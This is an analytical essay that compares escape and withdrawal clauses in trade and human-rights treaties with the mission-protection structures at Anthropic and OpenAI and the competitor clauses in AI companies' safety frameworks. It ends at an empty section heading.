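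Antidumping law is meant for unfair pricing, while the escape clause covers fair competition that harms a domestic industry. But an industry losing sales to imports can often present its case either way, and Bown thinks that governments increasingly used antidumping duties where the escape clause would have been appropriate. Nearly 10% of the formal disputes in the WTO's first years concerned the misuse of antidumping duties.

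Bown's explanation is that a dubious antidumping duty can cost a government less than an honest use of the escape clause, even if the duty is sure to end in a dispute, because WTO remedies apply only to the future. In an invented example, a government wants protection for three years and values it at 10 a year. If it uses the escape clause, it pays 4 a year in compensation and keeps 18 in all. If it imposes a dubious antidumping duty, it spends 3 on lawyers, loses the dispute after three years and removes the duty. It owes nothing for those three years, so it keeps 27. The two options would be equally attractive only if compensation fell to 1 a year.

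Sometimes the losing government also refunds the duties it collected. Australia settled a dispute with Switzerland over coated paper by ending its provisional duties and refunding them. The Australian paper industry still had some protection until then, and a refund to whoever paid the duty may not make up for exporters' lost sales.

Compensation can't have been the only obstacle to using safeguards. The 1995 safeguards agreement paused retaliation for three years, which by the arithmetic above should have made many safeguards cheaper than an antidumping duty that costs 3. Governments still imposed only 20 safeguards from 1995 to 2000, compared with 333 antidumping measures in the first three of those years.

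Two other differences probably mattered. A safeguard generally applies to imports from every country, so it angers every exporter, while an antidumping duty can single out a few. A government that brings an antidumping case also blames foreigners, whereas one that uses a safeguard has to admit that its own industry can't compete for the time being.

Before 1995, governments also used "voluntary" export restraints as a substitute for the escape clause. An exporting country agreed to sell less, usually because it expected something worse if it refused. Bown and McCulloch (2003) note that governments that wanted to limit imports from particular countries usually made such arrangements outside the GATT rather than argue over whether Article XIX allowed them to discriminate. The safeguards agreement banned export restraints, but the WTO's antidumping rules still let a foreign company end a case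 by promising to raise its prices, which reduces imports in much the same way.

This record does not show that governments escape without a reason. Bown and Crowley (2013) examined whether governments impose safeguards and antidumping duties after the sudden changes in trade that would tempt them to abandon an agreement altogether. According to *Safeguards and the Perils of Preferential Trade Agreements*, their evidence on American industries fits that pattern for both measures. So antidumping duties may partly serve the purpose that the models assign to an escape clause, though governments are less honest about why they impose them.

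Drafters of a company's commitments should consider all the ways out of them together, because a strict test on one clause may only push the company to use another that has no test.

### Restraint in a shared crisis

The 2008 financial crisis should have led many governments to use escape clauses. Demand for protection rose in dozens of countries at once, and collapsing sales made it easier for industries to prove injury. The average WTO member could also raise its tariffs by 18 percentage points without breaking its commitments. In *Cooperation in Hard Times*, Davis and Pelc (2017) cite an estimate that world trade would fall by 7.7% if every member raised its tariffs to the maximum allowed.

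The expected surge in new investigations under the rules on safeguards, subsidies and dumping did not happen. They increased in 2008 but stayed well below their 1999 and 2001 levels. To find out why, Davis and Pelc compared crises that struck one country alone with crises that many countries shared. They scored each country from 0 to 6 for each year, with one point for each kind of crisis it had, such as a banking crisis, a currency crisis or a default. Their main data cover 29 countries that use these measures (counting the European Union as one) from 1996 to 2011, broken down by product. They controlled for import volumes and for exchange rates, because a country that devalues its currency has less need of a tariff.

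| Crisis at home | Crisis abroad | Change in the estimated chance of an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | None | Up 10 percentage points |
| None | Severe | Up 8 percentage points |
| Severe | Severe | Down 2 percentage points |

The changes are relative to a year with no crisis anywhere. The second row can be explained simply by countries in crisis selling their surplus goods cheaply to whoever can still afford them. The third row is surprising because it should show the largest increase if governments only responded to pressure. These estimates are for extreme cases and have wide margins of error, but the pattern is statistically strong. Davis and Pelc find it again in tariff increases within the legal ceilings in 43 countries.

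They attribute this restraint to fear of retaliation. When every government is close to protecting its industries, one new tariff could lead the others to impose their own, and losing export markets does the most harm to an economy that is already weak. Politicians also had in mind the Smoot–Hawley tariff, the American law of 1930 that many blame for deepening the Depression. Mentions of it in the US Congress rose sharply during the Asian crisis of the late 1990s and again in 2009, though not in the American recession of 2001. The WTO and other bodies also published lists of new trade barriers, which reassured each government that the others were holding back.

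Other scholars have suggested that governments have been won over to free trade, or that companies with suppliers in many countries no longer want tariffs. Davis and Pelc reply, persuasively, that neither theory explains why governments still turn to protection when they alone are in trouble. The explanation based on fear is harder to confirm, because the data record what governments did, not what they feared.

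Flexibility can also do harm when governments don't use it. Pelc (2016), in *The Good News*, cites findings from an earlier chapter of his book that governments use escape measures more often after making more ambitious promises. He also found that unrestricted measures discourage trade just by being available, because exporters can't predict what they will face. Still, he considers it good news that governments had not abused the measures, even during the worst test the trading system had faced.

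Rival AI companies could face a shared crisis if several came under pressure to release a dangerous model in the same month. Whether they would hold back, as governments did in 2009, would depend on what they expected to lose. A government that started a tariff war would have lost exports it needed, whereas a company that expects its rivals to release anyway has little to lose by going first.

### The security exception

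Article XXI of the GATT is a much easier escape clause to use than Article XIX. It lets a government take any action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests if the action concerns nuclear materials or military supplies, or if there is a war or "other emergency in international relations". The government does not have to hold an investigation, pay compensation or set an end date. The words "which it considers" suggest that the clause is self-judging.

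Governments do not always take the easiest exit from an agreement. For about seventy years they hardly used the GATT's national security exception, although it was the easiest one available. When Sweden restricted shoe imports in 1975, arguing that an army needs a domestic supply of footwear, other members openly doubted this justification, and Sweden lifted most of the restrictions within two years. As late as 2016, Pelc wrote that governments had not begun to invoke the exception regularly to defend protectionist measures.

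Two years later the United States put tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, citing national security, and included close allies such as Canada. The United States and the members that objected each chose the legal label whose consequences they preferred. The European Union and several other members argued that the tariffs were really safeguards, which would entitle them to retaliate, and the EU put duties on American goods including whiskey and motorcycles. The United States answered that it had never invoked the safeguards agreement.

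The first ruling on the exception came in 2019, in a different case, after Ukraine complained about Russian limits on goods crossing Russia by road and rail. As *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* recounts, the WTO panel found that an emergency in international relations had existed between the two countries since 2014 and that the exception covered Russia's measures. Russia won, but the panel rejected its argument that no one could review the matter. The panel held that whether an emergency exists is a question of fact for the judges, while the government decides what its security requires, so long as it acts in good faith.

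In December 2022 other panels applied this approach to the American metal tariffs and found no emergency that could justify them. The United States rejected the rulings and appealed. The appeal could not be heard, because the United States had blocked the appointment of judges to the WTO's Appellate Body until it had none left. Pahis's *Appeals After the Appellate Body* explains that the winner may retaliate only after the appeals process has finished, so a losing government can postpone the penalty indefinitely by appealing "into the void". Nineteen members, not including the United States, announced a substitute for appeals among themselves in April 2020.

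In 2025 the United States raised its steel and aluminium tariffs to 50% under a domestic security law, and used the same law to impose tariffs on imported cars, copper and timber.

The wording of Article XXI did not change throughout this period. Governments had held back from using it because each expected the others to do the same, and perhaps because none wanted to be the first to claim that shoes or cars were a matter of national survival. Once a powerful member stopped holding back, the text gave the others little basis for objecting. Judges did establish that they could review the exception, but by then the member they ruled against had disabled the appeals court above them. A company's self-judging clause could similarly go unused for years under one set of managers, and that record would be very little help in predicting how their successors would use it.

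### Who suspends human rights

Human-rights treaties are the closer match for a company's mission. Three of them have a derogation clause: the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which is open to all states, and the European and American conventions on human rights. Under the Covenant, a state may suspend some rights in an emergency that "threatens the life of the nation", but only as far as the situation strictly requires. It must tell the United Nations which rights it has suspended, why, and when the suspension will end. It may never suspend certain rights, such as freedom from torture.

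Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss, in *Emergency and Escape*, collected every derogation they could find from these treaties. Thirty-three states had filed nearly 600 notices, 264 of them from Peru. To see which states use the clause, they also compiled a list of emergencies from the US State Department's yearly human-rights reports and other sources. Between 1977 and 2007, states that could have derogated were in an emergency in 1,193 country-years (one country in one year). They derogated in only about 20% of these.

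Hafner-Burton and colleagues estimate that being a stable democracy roughly doubled the odds that a state in an emergency would derogate, meaning that it would use a treaty's escape clause to suspend rights. Having courts that could strike down the executive's decisions also roughly doubled the odds, and states with both were the most likely to derogate. Their measure of courts covers only whether courts had this power, not whether judges dared to use it.

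They argue that a government derogates to win time from its own voters and judges. By filing a formal notice, the government tells them that the restrictions are lawful and will end, and gives them terms to hold it to. If the notice covers freedom of assembly in one region for twelve months, anyone can see whether the police are still breaking up meetings in month thirteen. When the British home secretary defended a derogation after the attacks of 11 September 2001, he told voters that his own head was "on the block" if he got it wrong. A government that no court or electorate can punish gains nothing from filing a notice, so it violates the treaty without one.

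The information in the notices supports this account. Stable democracies were more likely than other derogating states to specify both the rights they had suspended and the expected duration. States that depended heavily on aid or trade from the United States and the European Union were no more or less likely to derogate, which suggests that foreign penalties had little effect on the decision. The drafters had expected other states to challenge improper derogations, but such cases have been rare and have occurred only in Europe.

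States have been worse at keeping derogations temporary. Those that derogated once were far more likely to do so again. The United Kingdom had a derogation in force in 28 different years, Peru in 21, and Algeria and Israel in 17 each. Autocracies and states with weak courts tended to keep derogations in force for a long time, while stable democracies with strong courts did so only when political violence was extreme.

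### Whether abuses rise during a derogation

A government might file a proper notice of derogation and then ignore the limits on what it may suspend. *Do governments mean business when they derogate?* (Neumayer, 2013) examined violations worldwide from 1981 to 2008 and found that changes in violations during derogations varied by type of government. Autocracies committed more violations both of the rights they could lawfully suspend and of those they could not. Governments between autocracy and democracy violated some rights of each kind more often. Democracies showed no statistically significant change.

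Neumayer concludes that the Covenant fails to protect people where they most need it. The rise in torture or killing is a breach, since no emergency excuses either, but derogating may not have caused it. States derogate during wars and uprisings, when an autocracy would probably become more violent whether or not it notified the United Nations.

The Covid-19 pandemic allowed a better comparison, because nearly every government faced the same emergency at once and only some derogated. *Pandemic Pass?* (2024) followed 139 countries from March 2020 to June 2021. More than 100 countries declared emergencies, but only 23 derogated from the Covenant, filing 92 notices with an average length of 41 days. Those that derogated mostly kept to time limits and respected the rights they could not suspend. States that imposed emergency measures without derogating were more likely to discriminate, to set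 no end date and to violate those rights.

Guatemala filed 18 derogation notices and Peru 17, while the Nordic countries filed none, so the good behaviour of the states that filed can't be explained simply by their being rich, stable democracies. But governments chose whether to file, and one that planned to abuse its powers may have preferred not to draw attention to itself. Filing may have restrained governments, or those that filed may already have been willing to show restraint.

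Even the second possibility would be useful to outsiders, because if honest governments file notices and dishonest ones don't, a government that restricts rights without filing one deserves closer attention. A company's equivalent of a derogation would be a dated public statement of which safeguard it had suspended, why, and until when. The evidence suggests that such a statement would help most where a court, a regulator or the company's own staff could act on it.

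### Leaving altogether

States have used withdrawal clauses more often than famous cases suggest. Laurence Helfer, in *Exiting Treaties* (2005), counted more than 1,500 withdrawals between 1945 and 2004 among some 5,400 multilateral agreements. Since a multilateral agreement can have dozens of members, this is still a small share of all memberships. Some withdrawals were also routine updates, such as when a state ratifies a revised labour convention, which often removes it from the old version automatically.

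In *Hello, Goodbye* (2019), Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas found about 200 departures since 1945 across 493 international organisations. States were more likely to leave when their preferences had moved away from those of the other members, and when other important members had already left. Nationalist governments were not the main explanation over the whole period, although many commentators had blamed nationalism for recent exits such as Britain's from the European Union.

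Recent withdrawals have come in clusters. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger left the West African bloc ECOWAS together in January 2025. The United States gave notice that month of its withdrawal from the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement, and both withdrawals took effect in January 2026. Also in January 2026, President Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 more international bodies, including the United Nations climate convention, which the US Senate had approved in 1992.

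The World Health Organization's constitution has no withdrawal clause. When the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on a year's notice if it paid what it owed for that year. This set a price for leaving in advance, much like the arrangements that do best in the models. The United States gave the year's notice but left without paying its outstanding dues, and the organisation had no means of collecting the money from a government that no longer wanted anything from it. A party that is leaving for good has no reason to pay for the others' continued cooperation, so an exit fee works only if someone collects it beforehand or has power over the party that leaves.

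### Ukraine and the Mine Ban Treaty

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines "under any circumstances". It allows no reservations and has no escape clause. A member can withdraw by giving six months' notice and a full explanation of its reasons. But if it is engaged in an armed conflict when the six months end, the withdrawal doesn't take effect until the conflict ends. The drafters evidently wanted to stop states from leaving when they would most want to lay mines.

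No state left the Mine Ban Treaty for a quarter of a century. In the spring of 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced that they would withdraw. All five border Russia, which had never joined the treaty and was using mines heavily in Ukraine. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February. The treaty's rule delaying withdrawal during armed conflict did not apply, because all five states were at peace. They fit the pattern that von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found, since their view of mines had moved away from that of most other members and they left one after another.

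Ukraine had the strongest reason to want antipersonnel mines but no lawful way to get them. It belonged to the Mine Ban Treaty, which forbids members to acquire them, and because it was already at war, a withdrawal would not have taken effect until the war ended. In November 2024 the United States agreed to supply Ukraine with the mines. In July 2025 Ukraine notified the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty's operation. Several other members objected that the treaty can't be suspended.

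General treaty law offers Ukraine a little help. Under the Vienna Convention, a state may suspend a treaty that has no suspension clause if all the parties agree, or in narrow circumstances such as a fundamental change that nobody foresaw. Governments have rarely invoked fundamental change, because it could excuse almost anything. The argument is also awkward for Ukraine because, although war is a drastic change for the country that suffers it, the drafters of a ban on a weapon of war clearly foresaw that members might be at war.

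Defenders of flexibility can point out that Ukraine set the ban aside despite the rigid rule, which left it to write its own terms. With an escape clause, the other members could have required it to record every minefield, keep mines away from towns, report each year and begin clearance when the fighting stopped. The exit rule also gave states a reason to leave early. A government that thinks it may be invaded has to withdraw while it is still at peace, whether or not it will ever need the mines, as five governments did.

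Sceptics have a strong case against letting states suspend a landmine ban in wartime. States want mines mainly in wartime, so the ban would bind them only when they had little reason to use mines. Mines also go on killing civilians for decades after a war, so the harm would outlast the suspension. The drafters of the human-rights treaties reasoned similarly when they barred states from derogating from the ban on torture.

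The Mine Ban Treaty has so far survived an open breach, contrary to the formal models' worst prediction, that one such breach ends a rigid treaty for good. More than 160 states remained in the treaty after the five left, and members that objected to Ukraine's suspension did not respond by laying mines. Most of them had given up mines because of what the weapons do to civilians, and Ukraine's decision gave them no reason to want mines back. A promise made for such a reason can survive a breach that would destroy a tariff agreement, but the other members also have less to threaten the offender with.

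## Who can change the mission rules at Anthropic and OpenAI

Ukraine suspended the Mine Ban Treaty by notifying the United Nations. Nobody at Anthropic can weaken the company's mission lock that easily, because the trustees, co-founders, directors and employees each control part of it. People who bought shares in the November 2026 offering control almost none of it. OpenAI's lock has fewer parts, since one nonprofit foundation chooses the whole board.

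Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asks who can say no when commercial pressure conflicts with the mission. At Anthropic, that depends on the proposed change, because replacing a director, ending the trust and rewriting the company's purpose need different people's consent. A group that can't make one of these changes directly may be able to make another one first.

### Shares that carry votes but no profits

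Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes three special classes of share that have no claim on profits, so their only use is to distribute power.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes a majority of the directors through a single Class T share. The share has no expiry date and no vote on other stockholder matters. Zinner, citing the final prospectus, puts the majority at four of the seven directors and says the trust gained the right to elect them in February 2026.

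The seven co-founders' company holds the single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the general votes, including in the election of the other three directors. All the Class A shares together carry the remaining 49.9%, however many Anthropic issues, so the founders would win even if every other stockholder voted against them.

Lichtenberg reports that if a majority of the founders still at their company can't agree how to vote, their Class F votes follow the split among the Class A votes. Suppose three founders support a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains, while Class A holders vote 60% to 40% against it. The Class F votes then also split 60% to 40% against, and the proposal fails. Ordinary stockholders have real influence only when the founders are deadlocked.

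Class F lapses once the number of founders still at Anthropic has been below three for 90 days. Until then, the number of founders needed to direct it falls as founders leave, from four when all seven remain to two when only three do. Selling or donating shares makes no difference. The founders each own about 240 million Class A shares, together roughly a tenth of Anthropic, and have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes without giving up Class F.

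After Class F lapses, the general vote passes to the Class A holders. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story from October 2026, explains that the board will then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. This would slow any investor trying to take over the stockholder-elected seats, and the trust would keep its own seats.

Employees other than the co-founders hold Class E. It carries votes only on what Anthropic calls "certain limited matters", which Popular AI describes as specified protections. These votes may be the most important part of the structure, because they affect whether anyone can overrule the trust.

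### Replacing a director whom the trust elected

The trustees can replace one of their directors without the agreement of the founders or the public. Delaware law lets the holders of a class of shares remove the directors they elected without giving a reason. A sole holder can usually do this by written consent, without a meeting or notice period, unless the charter forbids it. A listed company must publicly report a director's departure within four business days.

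Zinner notes that the trust needs an additional approval for one of its four directors. If someone outside the trust controls that approval, the trustees can be sure of only three of the seven seats, the same number as the founders.

The trust can also lose its majority by leaving a seat empty. In early October 2026, according to loops, it had only three directors on the board because it had not yet replaced Jay Kreps, a software executive who had resigned in May. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and a director elected by investors. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so for several months the trust had the right to a majority but could not outvote management. The trust had also been slow to fill vacancies in 2024, when *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch,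 criticized it for not replacing two trustees who had left or filling a board seat that was open to it.

Someone who wanted different directors might try to change the trustees instead. Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewals, and appoint new trustees by majority vote after notifying the board's nominating and governance committee. Anthropic was able to put Daniela Amodei on that committee because Nasdaq exempts companies under a single controller from the rule that such committees be independent. The notice gives her a chance to object, but she can't veto an appointment.

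Trustees can also leave to work for Anthropic. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that Anthropic hired him to get him off the trust. But Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trustees as financially disinterested, and a trustee who hopes for a later job at the company is not entirely disinterested.

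Accounts differ on what the trust can do between board elections. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the Swiss magazine Bilanz's German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can stop company decisions. Popular AI points out that the registration statement says the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Both can be true if the trust acts through its directors. Under the September 2026 charter, Anthropic had to warn the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Loops interprets the warning as a way to let the trust's directors vote the step down.

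### Amending or ending the trust

The charter and the trust agreement define the trust's power. The charter gives Class T stock its votes, and the trust agreement sets the rules for the trustees who hold that stock. Ending the trust would require changing one of these documents or using an exit already written into one of them.

The charter is the harder of the two to change against the trustees' wishes. Delaware law gives each class of shares its own vote on any amendment that would adversely change that class's powers, even if the class has no other vote. Since the trust holds the only Class T share, it can block an amendment that takes away its right to elect directors. The founders' 50.1% doesn't count in that vote because they hold no Class T shares.

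There are ways around this protection. A share's original terms can provide for its powers to end when some event occurs, so that no amendment is needed. Or the trust agreement might let stockholders replace the trustees, and the new trustees could give the consent that the old ones had refused. The failsafe Anthropic described in 2023 must work in a similar way, because it did not depend on the trustees' consent. Stockholders also did not have to show that the trust had failed or that there was an emergency.

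Mowshowitz claims that under the current version of the failsafe, founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The share classes fit his reading. Class F has no vote on the trust's directors, so the founders probably can't override the trust with it alone. Anthropic has also created a share class for employees whose only function is to vote on a few matters, and overruling the trust is an obvious candidate for one of them.

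Popular AI's phrase "specified protections" suggests that Anthropic intends the employees as a safeguard. On that view, requiring their consent makes an override harder than if the founders could act alone. The two descriptions are compatible, because the same rule lets the founders overrule the trust and lets employees stop them.

How hard the override is to use depends on what share of employees must agree and whether some have more votes than others. Mowshowitz gives neither detail in his summary of the rule, so his claim is better treated as a careful reader's interpretation than as settled fact. A bare majority of staff might side with the founders in an ordinary quarrel with the trust, whereas 85% might do so only if the trust had done something indefensible. The 2023 staff revolt at OpenAI suggests that even a very high threshold might not prevent an override for long. Management also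 influences who can vote, because it decides whom to hire.

### Altering the public purpose

Anthropic can change the purpose in its charter without the trust's consent as a stockholder. The trust's Class T stock has no vote on general matters, and amending the purpose would not affect the stock's power to elect directors, so the trust can protect the purpose only through the board.

Under Delaware's default rule for amendments, Class F gives the founders all the stockholder votes they need. But the board has to propose the change first, which takes four of its seven directors. The founders elect three directors and the trust elects four, so if the founders' three are in favour, only one trust-elected director has to join them.

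An empty seat would make the change even easier. If the board had three trust-elected directors and three others, a chief executive with the tie-breaking vote he had under the charter before the offering could send the amendment to stockholders without any trust-elected director's support. The limit on conflicts of interest might stop him, although a change of purpose wouldn't clearly count as a conflict.

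If the trust's directors stayed united, the founders could take a longer route, first winning the employees' votes to end the trust, assuming Mowshowitz is right. With Class T gone, they could use Class F to elect the whole board, which could then propose a new purpose for Class F to approve. The employees would have voted on ending the trust, but they would vote on the new purpose only if that is one of the matters Class E votes on.

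Anthropic has considered what would happen if the trust disappeared. According to KSL, the filing says that such provisions are meant to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Even if Class T passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions, which protects the purpose from neglect by the share's new owner. It offers less protection against an owner who elects directors willing to amend the purpose, because after the amendment those directors would no longer have to follow the old one.

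Outsiders would have some warning of an amendment. Delaware requires at least ten days' notice of a stockholder meeting. If the founders approved the amendment in writing instead, federal securities rules would generally require Anthropic to send its voting stockholders an information statement at least 20 days before the amendment took effect. These rules also require a listed company to state briefly the reasons for a charter amendment. Anthropic's listing has therefore introduced a modest duty to explain. But nobody has the job of deciding whether the explanation is good enough, whereas GATT reviewers could have rejected the American case for protecting hatmakers.

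### What the older charter required

Before the offering, outside readers had studied the private company's charter closely and disagreed about whether stockholders could remove the trust at all.

The 2025 version allowed measures against the trust by two routes. One required support from 85% of the voting stock. The other required support from 75% of the founders' shares, 50% of the preferred shares from the first funding round and 75% of the other voting preferred shares. Google and Amazon held no voting shares, so neither could use its large stake to help pass or block such measures.

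Besides meeting these figures, an amendment affecting the trust needed the support of 75% of the board, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, which AI Lab Watch published after obtaining the charter from the state of Delaware. With seven directors that means six, so at least three of the trust's four directors would have had to agree. Some readers had treated the figures alone as enough to override the trust. That fitted the fear in the blog's earlier *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, which noted that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

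The same post cited one provision that kept Class T in place until the trust chose to convert it, and another that seemed to stop Anthropic from disempowering the Class T holder before then. The post said this reading "seems crazy", because the voting thresholds would then have little effect, and suspected a misunderstanding. Two years later, loops similarly concluded from the September 2026 charter that converting Class T required supermajorities of several share classes as well as the trust's consent.

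Loops's reading of the charter is more convincing. It explains the consent rule and is consistent with Delaware law, which gives a separate vote to a class whose powers are at stake. On this reading, the supermajorities were an additional lock that prevented friendly trustees and a few insiders from dissolving the arrangement on their own. But the trust may still have been unsafe, because the failsafe could be in the trust agreement. AI Lab Watch and loops both suspected this, but neither had the agreement.

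The older charter also limited what the trust's directors could do once elected. For certain matters listed in a private agreement with investors, the board needed the consent of either the investors' own director or 61% of all directors. The trust was eventually to fill three seats on what was then a five-seat board, or 60%, and the drafters apparently chose 61% so that those three directors could not reach it alone. The September 2026 charter no longer contained the rule, although loops thought the investors' agreement probably still gave their director some powers.

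### Who gained from the 2026 changes

The offering made the lock harder for outside investors to undo. Before it, holders of preferred stock elected one director and had their own place in the voting thresholds. New investors have only Class A shares, which can't win a general vote against the founders, or Class N shares, which usually have no vote. If future managers wanted to weaken the mission to please Wall Street, stockholders could sell their shares or complain, but they could not force the change through.

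Anthropic's founders can now change the company's purpose more easily because they no longer need to persuade any investor. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra voting power. They can now win any ordinary stockholder vote by themselves and choose three directors.

If the old 85% threshold still applied and votes were counted as in the new charter, the founders would start with 50.1 percentage points and need another 34.9, or about 70% of the Class A votes. Everyone else together could reach at most 49.9%. So even under the old threshold, Class F would have given the founders a veto over removing the trust and reduced the support they needed from others. If employees' votes have replaced those of investors, the founders would also be seeking that support from people who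 work for them instead of people who mostly wanted returns.

This is good for the mission if the founders care about it more than investors do. Anthropic claims as much in its filing, which calls them "distinctly equipped" to be its stewards. Their pledge to give away most of their shares supports the claim a little, since it reduces what they would personally gain from putting profit first. But the lock no longer does much to restrain the founders, who run the company and would feel competitive pressure before anyone else. In models of escape clauses, the party under pressure is the one that needs restraining.

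The trustees now elect a majority of the board, which they could not do until February, and the 61% rule no longer blocks them. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, because the trustees' share doesn't expire and the founders' does. Until then, the trustees share power with a group that can outvote all other stockholders and may need only its own staff to overrule them.

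### OpenAI's foundation

Like Anthropic, OpenAI has a separate body that protects its mission, but OpenAI's has wider powers. Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints all the directors of the company, OpenAI Group, and can remove them at any time. OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation with the same mission as the foundation, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

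A Delaware board has to propose any charter amendment, so a change to OpenAI's mission would have to start with directors chosen by the OpenAI Foundation, which could replace them if it disagreed. Investors who wanted a narrower mission could not start the process, however many shares they held. In June, Fortune (2026) treated the investors' failsafe at Anthropic as the key difference between the two companies' arrangements. That was before Class F, and Anthropic's investors have since lost much of their influence.

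OpenAI has no equivalent of the failsafe, so its lock depends heavily on the people who run the foundation. When the new structure took effect, seven of the foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board, including Sam Altman, the chief executive. If those directors decided that the mission was holding the company back, they could propose changing it as directors of the company and then not object as directors of the foundation. The foundation also owned about 26% of the company at that time and can spend the profits on charitable work. This gives its directors a reason to want a higher share price, which Anthropic's trustees do not have.

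The OpenAI foundation's commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California are the main outside check on changes to OpenAI's mission rules. No public authority has a comparable role at Anthropic.

### The routes measured against an escape clause

The table compares the routes by the features of an escape clause like Article XIX, assuming that Mowshowitz is right about the override and that Delaware's default rules govern a change of purpose.

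| Route | Trigger | Escape cost | Judge | Duration | Who can restore the old position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a trust-elected director at Anthropic | None | Finding a successor | The trustees | Until the trustees choose again | The trustees |
| Overrule or end Anthropic's trust | A large enough vote | Winning over the employees | Founders and employees | Permanent | The founders, with the board |
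| Change Anthropic's purpose | None | Winning over one trust-elected director | The board and the founders | Until another amendment | The board and the founders |
| Change the purpose of OpenAI's company | None | The attorneys general may object | The foundation's directors | Until another amendment | The foundation, through the board |

None of these routes requires an emergency, and none of the changes to a trust or purpose expires automatically. The first route is reversible because it leaves the trustees in charge. The second is nearly irreversible because it would eliminate the body with the strongest reason to restore the trust.

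Escaping the mission rules is difficult only because it requires persuading people, so the difficulty depends on who holds office. Winning over one trust-elected director might be almost impossible with one set of directors and easy with the next, even if the charter stays the same. The trust could make this harder by keeping all four of its seats filled. It can fill three of them without anyone else's consent, but the fourth requires an additional approval.

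## Escape clauses in AI companies' safety policies

Anthropic can change its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, more easily than its charter. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees can influence the result through the directors they elect, but they have no veto, and stockholders don't vote on the changes.

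Some safety frameworks contain a competitor clause, which is the closest thing AI companies have to a treaty's escape clause. But a company under pressure can also rewrite the framework, and if that is easier, the company will have little reason to use the clause.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. It sets two levels for each, High and Critical. A model with High capability would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI promises not to release such a model without adequate safeguards. A model with Critical capability could create a new kind of threat, so OpenAI must have safeguards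 in place even while developing it.

The competitor clause applies if another leading developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then lower the safeguards it requires for that kind of ability if it finds that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

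The public acknowledgement resembles the notice a government files when it suspends a human-rights obligation. But the clause has no time limit and doesn't require OpenAI to compensate anyone for using it. It is also self-judging, meaning that OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions for using it are met. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

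How far OpenAI may lower its safeguards depends on how careless its rival is. If OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of misuse attempts and the rival's stop 20%, OpenAI could go down to 21% and still be more protective. The condition about overall risk would then have to prevent most of the harm, and it works badly if several companies apply it separately. Suppose a reckless release has created a 1% chance of catastrophe, and five other developers would each add 0.05 percentage points by relaxing their safeguards. Each could reasonably call its addition small, but together they would raise the risk by a quarter, to 1.25%.

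Critics objected to the clause within a day (Fortune, 2025). They focused on OpenAI's statement that it "may adjust our requirements" after a rival's release. The next sentence of the announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, gives the conditions for such an adjustment.

OpenAI may not need the clause to take rivals into account. When the advisory group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers, among other factors, the risk that other companies' models already pose. The group could therefore accept weaker safeguards because of a rival's conduct as part of an ordinary decision, without announcing anything.

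### The corresponding terms at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic used to have a similar clause, in a footnote to the May 2025 version of its policy. It applied if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", since its own models would then add little to the total risk. If it did, it would have to acknowledge how dangerous AI systems, including its own, had become and "invest significantly" in persuading the US government to regulate them. This lobbying would have been a modest escape cost, unusual in that the public might have benefited from it. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic set no limit on how far it could lower its safeguards.

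Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026 and does not contain the footnote. Anthropic needs it less because its unconditional promises now cover less. The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, a future model might be able to replace the few experts who could design a new biological weapon. Anthropic plans to protect such a model at least as strongly as its current ones, and to apply those protections to a wider range of uses. It recommends a much more demanding standard for the industry, under which developers would make a strong argument that even a well-funded team could not misuse or steal the model. That would probably require security good enough to stop most hacking by governments.

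Google DeepMind's clause is the vaguest of the three. The 2025 text of its Frontier Safety Framework says that the company's adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Much like OpenAI's clause, this allows the company to depart from its protocols, but it doesn't require a finding or an announcement.

### How Anthropic's promises changed

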